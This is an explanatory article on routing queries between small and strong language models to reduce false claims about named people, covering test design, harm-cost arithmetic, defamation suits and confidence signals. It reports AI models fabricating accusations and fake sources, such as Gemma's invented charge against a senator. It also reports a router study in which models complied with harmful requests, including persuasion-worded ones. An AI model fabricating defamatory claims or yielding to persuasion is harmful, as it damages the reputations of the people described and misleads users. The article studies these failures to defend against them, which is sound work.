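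Refusals also make it harder to measure a model's knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47% on Li's test and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71%, but a refusal gets no credit even when the model could have answered correctly, so part of that gap may reflect refusals. *Beyond Questions* found that Llama 4 Scout produced only 6–8% of the known facts about a subject, however prominent the subject was, and that only about half of its statements were right. When a model gives so few facts, the usual effect of prominence can be hard to see. The effect is clear in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), where GPT-5's factual accuracy in long answers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones.

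### Gemma's false accusation

Developers can download Google's open Gemma models and run them on their own computers. In autumn 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn reported that Gemma had invented an accusation when asked whether anyone had accused her of a particular crime. The accusation was false, and the news articles Gemma linked to as sources were made up.

Nusca (2025), in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated…*, quotes Google's reply that Gemma was "built specifically for the developer and research community" and that Google had not meant it for consumers or for factual questions. Google also removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn rejected that answer in a second letter on 21 November, which her office published as *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). By her account, Google had called such errors unavoidable in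 large language models and said that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough. She replied that developers had already built the model into hundreds of products, where it would keep running. She also wrote that Gemini, Google's flagship model, had produced no fabrications when asked the same question, and that the harm was therefore "neither inevitable nor inherent to the technology".

Her point about downloaded copies is right, because taking a model off one website does nothing to the copies that other people hold. The comparison with Gemini gives her only some support, because it rests on one question and she doesn't say in her statement whether Gemini could search the web. Google may also have changed how Gemini handled the question after the first complaint. Li's figures support her more strongly. The smaller Gemma models almost never declined to answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong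 answers in as few as 10% of the cases where it lacked the right one, so Google evidently can train a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

The senator also saw the answer as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, but one politician's case can't show whether that pattern exists. A fair test would ask Gemma the same questions about politicians from several parties and compare the answers.

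Blackburn is far better known than most people, so an unfamiliar name wasn't the problem. The model had to recognise that the accusation in the question was unfounded. A business that chooses an open model because it is cheap to run can easily use it for something its maker says it isn't meant for. Google's reply leaves the testing to that business.

### Building a test set

Public benchmarks can narrow down the choice of model, but a business also needs to test models on its own users' questions. It should start with a random sample of real queries about named people, because only a random sample can show how often users get wrong answers. A separate set of deliberately hard questions will reveal failures too rare for the sample to catch. The business has to report the two results separately, because the hard set would have a much higher error rate than ordinary use, as OpenAI warns is the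 case for its flagged conversations.

The people in the test should range from famous to almost unknown. Li found that a subject's Wikipedia page views predicted models' knowledge of it better than the number of language editions with an article on it did, although only 78 questions had the necessary data. For people without an article, the number of web pages that mention them is a rough substitute. The test should also include some invented people, with names checked to make sure no real person shares them. The correct response to a question about an invented person is "I don't know."

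Several versions of the same question show how much the wording matters. The examples below assume that Maria Keller never lost her licence.

| Type of question | Invented example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What is Maria Keller known for? | Gives correct facts, or says that it doesn't know |
| Adverse claim | Did Maria Keller ever lose her medical licence? | Says no on the basis of a real source, or says that it doesn't know |
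| False premise | In what year did Maria Keller lose her medical licence? | Rejects the premise, or says that it can't confirm it |
| Shared name | Was Dr Keller ever suspended? | Asks which Dr Keller the user means |

The test must also include people who have lost their licences. Otherwise a model that denied every accusation would get a perfect score, even though it would reassure patients about surgeons whom a regulator had struck off. For each real case, the business can add a similar surgeon with a clean record and ask the same questions about both.

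Questions about people who share a name should form their own group. Li flagged 59 of the 345 questions about researchers because another established researcher had exactly the same name, and left them out of the scores because no model could know which person was meant. Excluding them made sense for measuring knowledge, but real users ask such questions, and a model that merges two people can attach a true accusation to the wrong person.

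The answer key will contain mistakes unless somebody checks it. When Li's project checked candidate questions about obscure subjects against other web sources, between 33% and 46% failed. Correcting five answers moved all five questions to an easier level, because models that had seemed wrong were right. Scores also depend on the sources graders check answers against. When *The Chronicles of RiDiC* added Wikipedia search results and linked pages to those sources, Qwen and Llama models scored higher on rare subjects in English. For claims about a person's professional record, the regulator's register is a better source than a general database. The strong model's answers should never serve as the key, since that would hide all its errors and penalise the small model for disagreeing with it.

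Graders should mark each claim separately. Suppose a model writes that Keller is a surgeon, that she trained in Vienna and that she lost her licence in 2019. Even if the first two claims are right, a false third claim could ruin her. OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one error, and a business should do the same. It should also separately count false claims that reflect badly on the person, and check that every cited source exists and supports the claim. In Li's grading of questions about people, a model earned full credit only if it named something verifiable, such as a paper or a co-author, because it could have guessed the person's field.

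The test has to run on the system users will get, with search on if the product uses it. A second run without search shows what happens when the search finds nothing.

Suppose the invented business tests both models on a random sample of 1,000 named-person queries and counts declined questions separately from wrong answers. The totals below match the error rates of 30% and 10% used so far.

| Prominence of the person (invented results) | Questions | Wrong answers, small model | Wrong answers, strong model |
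|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| Middling | 400 | 150 | 30 |
| Obscure | 300 | 120 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |

Using the strong model for everyone would prevent 200 wrong answers, 120 of them about moderately well-known people. If the business could afford to escalate only 40% of its named-person queries, it would prevent the most errors by escalating the queries about that group. The strong model still gets 20% of the questions about obscure people wrong, so escalation alone won't make those answers safe. That estimate comes from 300 questions, so the true error rate could easily be from 15% to 25%.

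The business should also compare the two models question by question, because the totals may not show new errors. The strong model might correct 220 of the small model's wrong answers but give 20 wrong answers where the small model had been right or had declined. There would be 200 fewer wrong answers overall, but the system would have made false statements about 20 people only because it escalated the questions.

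## Pricing an error and routing by stakes before an answer is written

A question is difficult for a model if the model is likely to get it wrong. Its stakes are the harm that a wrong answer would do. A small model may well fail at an obscure chess problem, but the player would lose only a few minutes. A system that sends only difficult questions to its strong model will pay for that model to work on the chess problem and may leave the question about Maria Keller's licence to the small model.

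### How much harm justifies the strong model

A business can weigh difficulty and stakes together by treating harm as a cost. Let H be the average harm of a wrong answer to some type of query, in dollars. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the small model and the strong model get such a query wrong, and c₁ and c₂ what they charge. Using the small model then costs c₁ + p₁ × H on average, and using the strong one costs c₂ + p₂ × H. The strong model is the better choice when

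H × (p₁ − p₂) > c₂ − c₁

The strong model is worth using when the harm of an error times the drop in error probability exceeds the extra cost. In the invented example, the strong model lowers the chance of a wrong answer about a person from 0.30 to 0.10, a drop of 0.20. It costs $0.019 more per query if a router picks it at the start, or $0.02 more in a cascade, where the business has already paid for the small model's answer. Dividing either extra cost by 0.20 gives a break-even harm of about $0.10 per wrong answer. The business should therefore use the strong model for questions about people if wrong answers to them do more than about ten cents' worth of harm on average.

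On ordinary queries the drop is only 0.06, so the break-even harm is about 32 cents. If a wrong answer wastes one minute for someone who earns $30 an hour, it costs 50 cents, and the rule favours the strong model for ordinary queries too. A business that uses the small model for them is assuming that errors cost less than the break-even amount, or is not counting its users' time.

The rule depends on how much the strong model reduces the probability of error, and it does not always help with the types of query that the small model handles badly. In the invented test results by prominence, the drop is 30 percentage points for people of middling prominence, so the break-even harm is about 6 cents. For well-known people the drop is under 7 points and the break-even harm is about 29 cents. If both models lack a fact and are equally likely to make one up, the drop is zero, and no amount of harm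 justifies paying for the strong model. The system instead needs to consult a source, refer the question to a person or decline to answer.

The average harm can easily exceed ten cents because a few errors do far more harm than the rest. Most wrong answers about people give the wrong university or year and harm nobody. But if one in 10,000 costs somebody $10,000, the average harm is $1, ten times the break-even figure. The business only has to decide whether the average is above or below ten cents, so it doesn't need a precise estimate of H.

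However, the strong model might mostly correct harmless errors. Suppose that in 1,000 answers about people, the small model makes 300 errors, including 10 false accusations, and the strong model makes 100, including 8 false accusations. If only the accusations do harm, the strong model lowers the rate of harmful errors by 0.002, and a false accusation has to cost $9.50 before the strong model is worth its price. A false accusation against a surgeon probably does far more damage than that, but the threshold is a hundred times higher than if every error did equal harm.

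### Sending every question about a person to the strong model

If the invented business sends all 20,000 named-person queries to the strong model, those answers cost $400 a day, $380 more than with the small model, and the business avoids 4,000 wrong answers about people each day. The whole system then costs $1,380 a day. A cascade that escalates the same queries along with 180,000 ordinary ones costs $5,000 a day and makes as many errors about people.

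To do this, the business needs a detector that recognises named-person queries. It could be a program that spots personal names or a small classifier trained on labelled examples, but no detector finds every case.

| System (invented example, per day) | Total cost | Named-person queries that the strong model answers | Wrong answers about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $1,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
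| Router with a perfect detector | $1,380 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Detector that finds 90%, no false alarms | $1,342 | 18,000 | 2,400 |
| Detector that finds 90% and also flags 5% of ordinary queries | $2,273 | 18,000 | 2,400 |

If a detector finds 90% of the high-stakes queries and sends them to the strong model, that model gives 1,800 wrong answers. The small model answers the 2,000 queries the detector misses and gets 600 wrong, so a tenth of the high-stakes queries produces a quarter of the errors. This estimate may be optimistic because it treats the missed queries as no harder than the rest.

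False alarms cost more than the queries the detector is meant to find. Flagging 5% of ordinary traffic sends 49,000 extra queries to the strong model and adds $931 a day. The strong model also prevents 2,940 errors on those queries, so the money isn't entirely wasted.

The same arithmetic helps to set the detector's sensitivity. Suppose a more sensitive setting finds 1,000 more named-person queries but also flags 30,000 more ordinary ones. It costs another $589 a day and prevents 200 wrong answers about people, which works out to $2.95 per wrong answer prevented, ignoring any benefit from better answers to the ordinary queries. A business should use the more sensitive setting if it puts the average harm from a wrong answer at $5, but not if it puts it at 50 cents.

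### What courts have said about false answers

Lawsuits over false AI statements give some idea of what an error can cost the company responsible. None of the rulings described here awards damages, and most came early in a case.

In October 2025 Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements its AI tools made about him. He is asking for $15 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July. To decide the motion, she assumed that Starbuck's allegations were true, but she did not rule on whether they are or whether Google is liable.

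At this stage a Delaware claim only has to be possible, and the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes the state's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Adams even let Starbuck rely on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was using the chatbot as evidence while calling it unreliable. The objection seems strong, since a chatbot normally has no access to its conversations with other people. It may succeed once there is evidence to examine.

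Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google says Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and that he hasn't named anyone the statements misled. A Google spokesperson also said that most of the complaints concerned Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that Google had dealt with them in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) likewise describes a suit about Bard. But the 22 statements all date from August to October 2025, more than a year after Google merged Bard into Gemini. Adams uses "Google AI" for all the company's tools, so her opinion doesn't show whether each statement came from a small model or a large one.

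Google also relies on its warnings that AI answers may be wrong. Adams left that question for later because she had no evidence of which users saw which warning. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that Google cited, OpenAI won in May 2025 partly on such warnings, but only after both sides had gathered evidence. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that the man who received the false answer doubted it at once and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. The court also found that Walters, a radio host, had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice.

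Public figures suing for defamation in the United States have to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck alleges that he sent Google's legal department two written notices before the statements he is suing over, and Adams held that these could support his claim. A business should therefore expect an error about someone to cost it more once that person has complained. It can immediately add the person's name to a list so that the small model no longer answers questions about them.

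Complaints are also central to *Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that James Keene, an author and television producer, filed a new complaint on 14 October. He alleges that Google apologised to him privately in 2025 but that false statements kept appearing until late September 2026, sixteen months after he first complained. These allegations are not yet proven.

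Google argued in a January brief, described in Mealey's *Google* (2026), that disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking Overviews as fact. The judge found that the two sides dispute whether a disclaimer appeared. Google had not answered the new complaint by mid-October. The damages sought are at least $2.5 million on the complaint's first page, but apparently $250 million in a later passage. A business can learn very little from such sums about what an error really costs.

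The Regional Court of Munich went further and ruled against Google over Overviews that falsely linked two publishing companies to dubious business practices. The warning notice behind the summary was about a different company, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The press reported the ruling in June 2026, and PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* indicates that it dates from 28 May. The case concerns the reputations of companies, but the same error could easily happen to a person.

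Google argued that it was only aggregating third-party information and that users could check the linked sources. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements because they made claims that the linked pages did not. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court issued a temporary injunction and ordered Google to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google called the errors specific and narrow and said it would appeal.

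European courts don't always side with the plaintiff. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court dismissed a case that plastic surgeons had brought over an AI Overview, finding that the summary was not false when read as a whole.

### When somebody else bears the harm

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over a false statement about it in an AI Overview. Customers cancelled contracts afterwards, and the company wants more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Wolf River found out why it was losing business, but a surgeon in Keller's position may never do so.

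The value of H depends on whose losses are counted. For the invented business, using the strong model on all named-person queries costs about $139,000 more a year and prevents 1.46 million wrong answers. If the business expects those errors to bring one $1 million lawsuit every ten years, its expected legal bill is $100,000 a year, or about 7 cents per error. That is below the break-even figure, so a business that counts only its own losses will keep the small model. If the errors do an average of $1 of harm to the people they describe, the business saves $39,000 a year while those people lose $1.46 million.

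Lawsuits can make the business pay for some of that harm. The Munich court observed that if Google weren't responsible for its summaries, people harmed by them could sue neither Google nor the websites it had drawn on. But suing takes money and proof. Private individuals in the United States often need to show only negligence, which is easier than proving actual malice. However, they are less likely than an activist with a large following to discover the error and find a lawyer.

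H should therefore include harm to the person the answer describes, even if that person could never sue. No dataset contains the right figure, so someone in the business has to choose one, and an auditor should be able to find out who chose it and why.

### Why most routers look for difficulty

Most routers predict which model would write the better answer, because data on that is easy to collect.

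In *RouteLLM*, a well-known example, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) started from about 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They added about 120,000 comparisons that GPT-4 had judged, at a cost of around $700. From these they trained routers to estimate the probability that the strong model's answer would win. The router uses the strong model if that probability is at least a threshold, α, so a higher α saves more money.

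Ong and colleagues tried several designs. One gives more weight to votes on past questions similar to the new one. Another represents each question and each model as a list of numbers and combines them into a score. Two others use language models, one small and one with 8 billion parameters, trained to make the prediction directly. The routers cut costs by more than half on some benchmarks with little loss of quality. They still worked when both models were replaced with others the routers had not seen in training.

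The training data included only the question and the winner, so the router learned the same thing whether an answer lost because it was clumsy or because it slandered someone. Voters probably also missed many false claims about people. Someone who has never heard of Maria Keller can't tell an accurate biography from an invented one, and may prefer the invented one because it has more detail.

Other early routers used automatic quality scores instead of votes. Ong and colleagues describe Hybrid-LLM, which learned from a program's scores for the answers, and Zooter, which learned from the scores of reward models (models trained to rate answers). These labels are cheaper than human votes, but they don't record harm either, because harm usually comes later, to somebody outside the conversation.

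The usual measure of a router's success, which Ong and colleagues report, is how much of the quality gap between the two models it recovers. This measure can make a perfect stakes router look like a failure. In the invented example, the strong model would make 62,800 fewer errors a day than the small one across all traffic. The stakes router prevents 4,000 of them, so it recovers only 6% of the gap, even though it prevents as many errors about people as the strong model can.

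Routers may not even estimate difficulty well. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested them on easy questions that a small model could answer as well as a strong one, so a good router would have sent nearly all of them to the small model. One of the RouteLLM routers sent every simple mathematics question and programming task to GPT-4o, the strong model in the test. It seems to have learned to classify mathematics and programming as hard, largely regardless of the question itself.

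The same router sent only 4% of a set of harmful requests to GPT-4o. The small model, Mistral-7B, complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused every request in plain wording and complied with 60% of those that used persuasion. The router was saving money on requests that the stronger model handled more safely. Of two commercial routers from Amazon, one sent 69% of the harmful requests to its stronger model and the other sent 10%. The models are now old, and Amazon may have changed its routers since.

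Kassem and colleagues also tested the router on 200 real prompts that contained personal information. It split them fairly evenly between the two models, which did not concern the researchers. For a business that wants the strong model to answer every question about a person, an even split would be a serious failure. In the invented example, it would leave 4,000 wrong answers about people a day, twice as many as with a perfect detector. The prompts are only loosely comparable to that business's questions, though, because a prompt can contain personal details without asking for facts about anyone.

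A router's tendency to decide by topic could help it account for stakes. How much an error would matter depends heavily on whether a question is about a person, a medicine or a court deadline, and a classifier can learn to recognise such topics. A business can then keep an ordinary router and give it a lower threshold for protected topics. For instance, if α is 0.6 for most queries and 0 for named-person queries, every named-person query that the classifier recognises goes to the strong model.

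An intermediate threshold is harder to justify because the harm rule depends on how much the strong model reduces the probability of error, which a preference probability doesn't measure. A 60% chance that people would prefer the strong model's answer does not mean that the model is 60 percentage points less likely to be wrong. The business has to measure the reduction for each type of query or estimate it for each query separately.

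### ChatGPT's routing of people in distress

OpenAI has routed by stakes on a very large scale. In 2025, the ChatGPT router checked for signs of psychological distress as well as for questions that needed more reasoning, and it sent conversations showing distress to reasoning models that OpenAI considered better suited to them. A router that checked only for difficulty could leave a distressed person's message with the fast model, because the message may be easy to answer fluently even though a careless reply can do serious harm.

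When OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users in December 2025, they also lost the distress routing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI justified the change by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, now did better on safety benchmarks. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored at least as high as the reasoning models on most of these benchmarks, including mental health and emotional reliance.

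The harm rule supports this reasoning, because however high the stakes, there is no point in switching models if the second is no safer than the first. But the scores only compare models on test prompts. They don't measure how many people in distress the router had detected, or whether those people got better replies as a result. The reasoning models also did better on some benchmarks, and in a high-stakes area those exceptions deserve the closest look.

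This kind of justification also no longer holds once the default model changes. GPT-6 Luna, the newer free default, scored well below GPT-5.6 Luna on avoiding emotional dependence in users under 18. OpenAI would have to repeat the comparison with its reasoning models to know whether free users are still as safe without the routing. It kept automatic switching for safety on the Plus and Pro plans, which suggests it still thinks some conversations need a different model.

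### Questions that a name detector misses

A detector that looks for names in the latest message will miss many questions about people. A user might ask "Who is Maria Keller?" and then "Was she ever suspended?" The second question is riskier, but it contains no name, so the router sends it to the small model. The 10% of queries that a detector misses may therefore include a disproportionate number of accusations.

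The simplest remedy is to keep using the strong model for the rest of any conversation that mentions a person. If each of the 20,000 named-person queries were followed by two unrelated ones, this would send 40,000 ordinary queries to the strong model and cost an extra $760 a day. The system could instead have a model rewrite each follow-up as a complete question, such as "Was Maria Keller ever suspended?", before the detector reads it. That is cheaper, but if the conversation has mentioned two women, the rewritten question may name the wrong one.

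A name can also appear late in a conversation. A user may describe a dispute with "my surgeon" for ten messages and name her in the eleventh, or upload a letter that names her. By then the small model may have written several replies about her. When a name appears, the system should pass the whole conversation to the strong model and ask it to check the earlier replies as well as answer the new question. A router that chooses a model only at the start of a conversation can't do this.

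A detector can miss questions that identify a person without naming anyone. For example, "Has the head of surgery at the town hospital ever been sued?" can point to exactly one person. A detector may also mistake companies, streets and fictional characters for people, or ordinary words such as "rose" and "mark" for names, but those mistakes only cost money. A detector that recognizes mostly English names could miss people with other names more often. If models also have less information about those people, as Li found for researchers with common East Asian names, both faults would affect the same group.

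A detector can't resolve shared names. It may correctly send a question about "Dr Keller" to the strong model, which may then describe the wrong Dr Keller, much as Google's summary confused the Munich publishers with another company. If the conversation includes no detail that identifies the person, such as a city or hospital, the system should ask the user who they mean before any model answers.

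To find out how much a detector misses, the business has to check queries the detector did not flag. In the invented example, only about 2,000 of the 982,000 unflagged queries are about people, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain roughly two. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 20, enough for a rough estimate. Searching the unflagged queries for words such as "she", "Dr" and "accused" finds examples faster but can't show how common they are.

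A router that reads the question perfectly can still miss a risk that appears only in the answer. "Which surgeons in Vienna have lost their licences?" names nobody, but the small model may answer with three names. A router can learn to treat requests for lists of people as named-person queries, but it can't predict that a question about a hospital's history will lead the small model to mention a surgeon's dismissal. To catch that, the system has to examine the small model's answer before the user sees it.

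## Choosing a signal that the small model is wrong

A cascade can judge the small model's answer by recording how probable each word was, asking the model how sure it is, comparing the answer with other answers, or reading the model's internal activity. Each method produces a confidence score. The methods differ a lot in cost, but all of them can miss a false answer that the model gives with every sign of confidence, and this weakness matters for questions about people.

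### Calibration and ranking

Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of right answers. If a score is well calibrated, 80% of the answers that score 0.80 are right. AUROC measures how well the score ranks answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones give 1.

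A score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. In the invented test of 1,000 named-person queries, the small model gave 300 wrong answers. A score of 0.70 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers were not wrong, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it couldn't help choose which queries to defer. Suppose another score is 0.99 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated, because answers that score 0.95 are never right. If the system deferred only queries whose answers scored below 0.80, it would deliver all 300 errors, but raising the threshold to 0.97 would catch them all.

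Ranking matters more than calibration for a cascade, because a business with some checked answers can set the threshold where the score best separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration matters when the business has no checked answers or wants to multiply the chance of an error by the harm it would do.

### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a score based on these probabilities needs no extra model calls. The difficulty is combining them into one number. Their product is the probability of the whole answer. Their geometric mean, the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens, adjusts for length. Their minimum is the probability of the least likely token.

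Suppose the small model writes a 60-token biography of Maria Keller that gives the wrong year for the loss of her licence. The model assigns the year, a single token, a probability of 0.15 and every other token a probability of 0.98. The table compares the biography with a fully correct 200-token answer and a five-token reply that contains the same wrong year.

| Answer (invented example) | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
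|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, false year | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 60 tokens, false year | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 200 tokens, all correct | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A threshold of 0.80 on the geometric mean defers the short reply but lets the biography through, because the biography's 59 predictable tokens keep the mean high despite the doubtful one. The product falls with every token, so it gives the correct answer the lowest score. Only the minimum separates the false answers from the true one.

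Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Model Cascades* that a model can be rightly confident about articles and grammar, while the tokens that matter in a factual answer are often names. In their translation tests, deferring based on the product of token probabilities mostly sent long outputs to the larger model, and deferring based on the average over-corrected by sending short ones.

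On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, cascades that used the product or the minimum of the token probabilities did 13% worse than random deferral, on a measure that averages quality over all deferral rates. Cascades that used the average did about 4% better than random, and a rule trained on the whole spread of token probabilities did 15% better. No fixed summary was best on every dataset. The minimum may have picked out questions that neither model could answer, where escalation gains nothing. The models were very weak by current standards, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current models.

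A correct answer can also have a low minimum probability. If a model could equally well have written "surgeon" or "physician", each word gets a middling probability even though both are true. The margin, the gap between the two most probable options, has the same problem in prose. It works better when the options are few and fixed, as in a multiple-choice test, because the second most probable option is then a different answer rather than a rewording.

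### Confidence stated in words

Businesses that use closed models often can't see token probabilities. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't provide them to developers and that OpenAI disables them for reasoning models. A business can instead ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after its answer, which adds a few output tokens.

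Burleigh tested this at Khan Academy, an online education provider. Three small models judged from a pupil's conversation with a chatbot whether the pupil had understood a mathematical idea, and then stated their confidence. A larger model from each company also judged every case, so Burleigh could simulate a cascade at any threshold. Three experts had rated each of the 2,100 cases, and their majority view counted as the right answer. The table gives accuracy as kappa, which is agreement with the experts beyond what chance would produce.

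| Cascade | AUROC of stated confidence | Escalation rate | Cost saved | Kappa: small model alone | Kappa: cascade | Kappa: large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 76% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 49% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 81% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

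The Gemini cascade saved the most money but was still measurably less accurate than the large model. Flash-Lite gave only three confidence values, nearly always close to 100, although it was right 89.5% of the time. Even a threshold of 0.99 escalated only 13% of the decisions. The remaining errors had confidence values at or near the maximum, as did the right answers, so no threshold could separate them.

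GPT-5.4 nano, by contrast, was underconfident. It was right 88% of the time, but its average confidence was about 82%. The cascade therefore escalated nearly half the decisions, which lost much of the saving but did little harm to accuracy.

In the Claude result, Haiku alone was already so close to Opus that the cascade had little room to improve on it. Burleigh found no statistically detectable loss from using the cascade instead of Opus alone, but the 95% confidence interval allows a loss of up to 0.039, slightly more than the whole gap of 0.036 between Haiku and Opus.

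Stated confidence was also least useful on the hardest cases. Haiku's AUROC was 0.876 where the three experts agreed and 0.620 where they split, although some of its "errors" on the split cases may have been defensible judgments.

These results may not carry over to questions about people, because a question about a surgeon, for example, depends on facts the model may never have stored, while everything it needs to judge a pupil is in the conversation. Burleigh cites earlier tests in which the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.627 for GPT-4. Newer models exceeded 0.7, and GPT-5 mini did about as well on factual questions, including some about little-known subjects. The newer models' scores are better than guessing but well below Haiku's.

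### Agreement among answers

A system can also collect several answers and check whether they agree. In *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2025), several small models answer each question, and the system keeps the most common answer if a large enough share of them agree on it. Otherwise the question goes to larger models. The method needs no training and only about 100 checked examples to set the agreement threshold.

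If k small models each cost c₁ per query, the average cost is k × c₁ + r × c₂, where r is the escalation rate and c₂ is the strong model's cost. With three small models and an escalation rate of 20%, the invented business would pay $7,000 a day instead of $5,000. If it used the extra models only for named-person queries, they would add $40. Kolawole and colleagues found that the extra calls add little to the total cost when the small models are at least 50 times cheaper than the large one. When they are only five times cheaper, the method has to run them in parallel to save anything. Running them in parallel reduces delay and makes use of idle hardware, but a business that pays by the token still pays for every model.

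Agreement-based cascading cut the average price by a factor of 2 to 25 compared with other cascades built on rented models, at similar accuracy. The tests used tasks with short answers that a program can compare, such as sorting news headlines or solving arithmetic problems. Kolawole and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, such as biographies, where two correct answers may have no sentences in common.

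Agreement between models is weaker evidence when a question has few plausible answers. If three models each picked a year at random from 50 plausible ones, they would all agree once in 2,500 tries. If they answered yes or no at random, they would all agree a quarter of the time. If each independently had an 80% chance of saying yes, they would all agree just over half the time. A question like "Did Maria Keller lose her medical licence?" is therefore poorly suited to a vote. Comparing the dates and authorities that the models give to support a yes would be more informative.

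Semantic entropy extends the idea to answers in prose, using one model instead of several. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second program decides. The score is then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

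where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the different meanings, which the system can estimate by the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If six give one year, three give another and one gives a third, it is about 0.90, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treated every wording as different.

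The same study has one of the few direct tests on claims about people. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and Farquhar and colleagues checked 150 claims by hand. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the system measured how much the answers varied. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But the test was small, and the method needs dozens of extra calls for each long answer.

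Ten samples are expensive even when the answer is short. In the invented example, they would cost $0.01 per query, half the price of the strong model. With the original answer and the 30% of queries that are escalated, the average cost would be $0.017 per query, only 15% less than sending every named-person query straight to the strong model. Sorting the answers by meaning would reduce that saving.

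Sending uncertain questions to a larger model may work better than re-running the small one. *JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) studied decision models, which score every option on a fixed menu in one pass without writing any text. Running the model twice with the options in a different order cut its calibration error from 0.09 to 0.03, but sixteen passes raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on average. On 250 requests that the model had to classify, escalating those it was least confident about to a larger model gave 76.0% accuracy using 2.4 units of computing, while re-running the small model with the options in different orders gave 65.2% using 2.0 units.

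Semantic entropy sometimes raises false alarms too. When a model answered some questions about a company's launch with "1998" and others with "1 October 1998", the method counted two meanings and wrongly flagged an error. More seriously, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Probes on hidden states

Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes in its layers while it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether the model is making an error. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them. The simplest version computes

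chance that the token is made up = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, training fixes w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A name or date takes the score of its most suspicious token, so the confident tokens around it can't hide it. Once trained, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

Training costs the most because it requires thousands of names and dates labeled as real or made up. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label them. When they planted errors in Wikipedia passages to check the labels, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

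On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. Token entropy and semantic entropy were both at only about 0.71. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the real names and dates, the better probe still missed more than a quarter of the made-up ones. If false alarms were independent, a long answer with ten correct details would have a 65% chance of at least one. When Obeso and colleagues stopped the model at the first suspicious token on SimpleQA, reducing made-up answers by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones. They consider the method still too unreliable for high-stakes use.

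The probes detect made-up details, so they can miss a false connection between real ones. For example, "Maria Keller lost her medical licence" could be false without containing an invented name or date. Detecting such a claim would take a probe trained on whole claims, which are harder to label.

A business can't see a closed model's hidden states, but it can run the closed model's answer through an open model and apply a probe to the open model's hidden states. This requires an extra pass. In tests on five open models, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.02 to 0.04 lower when the text came from another model.

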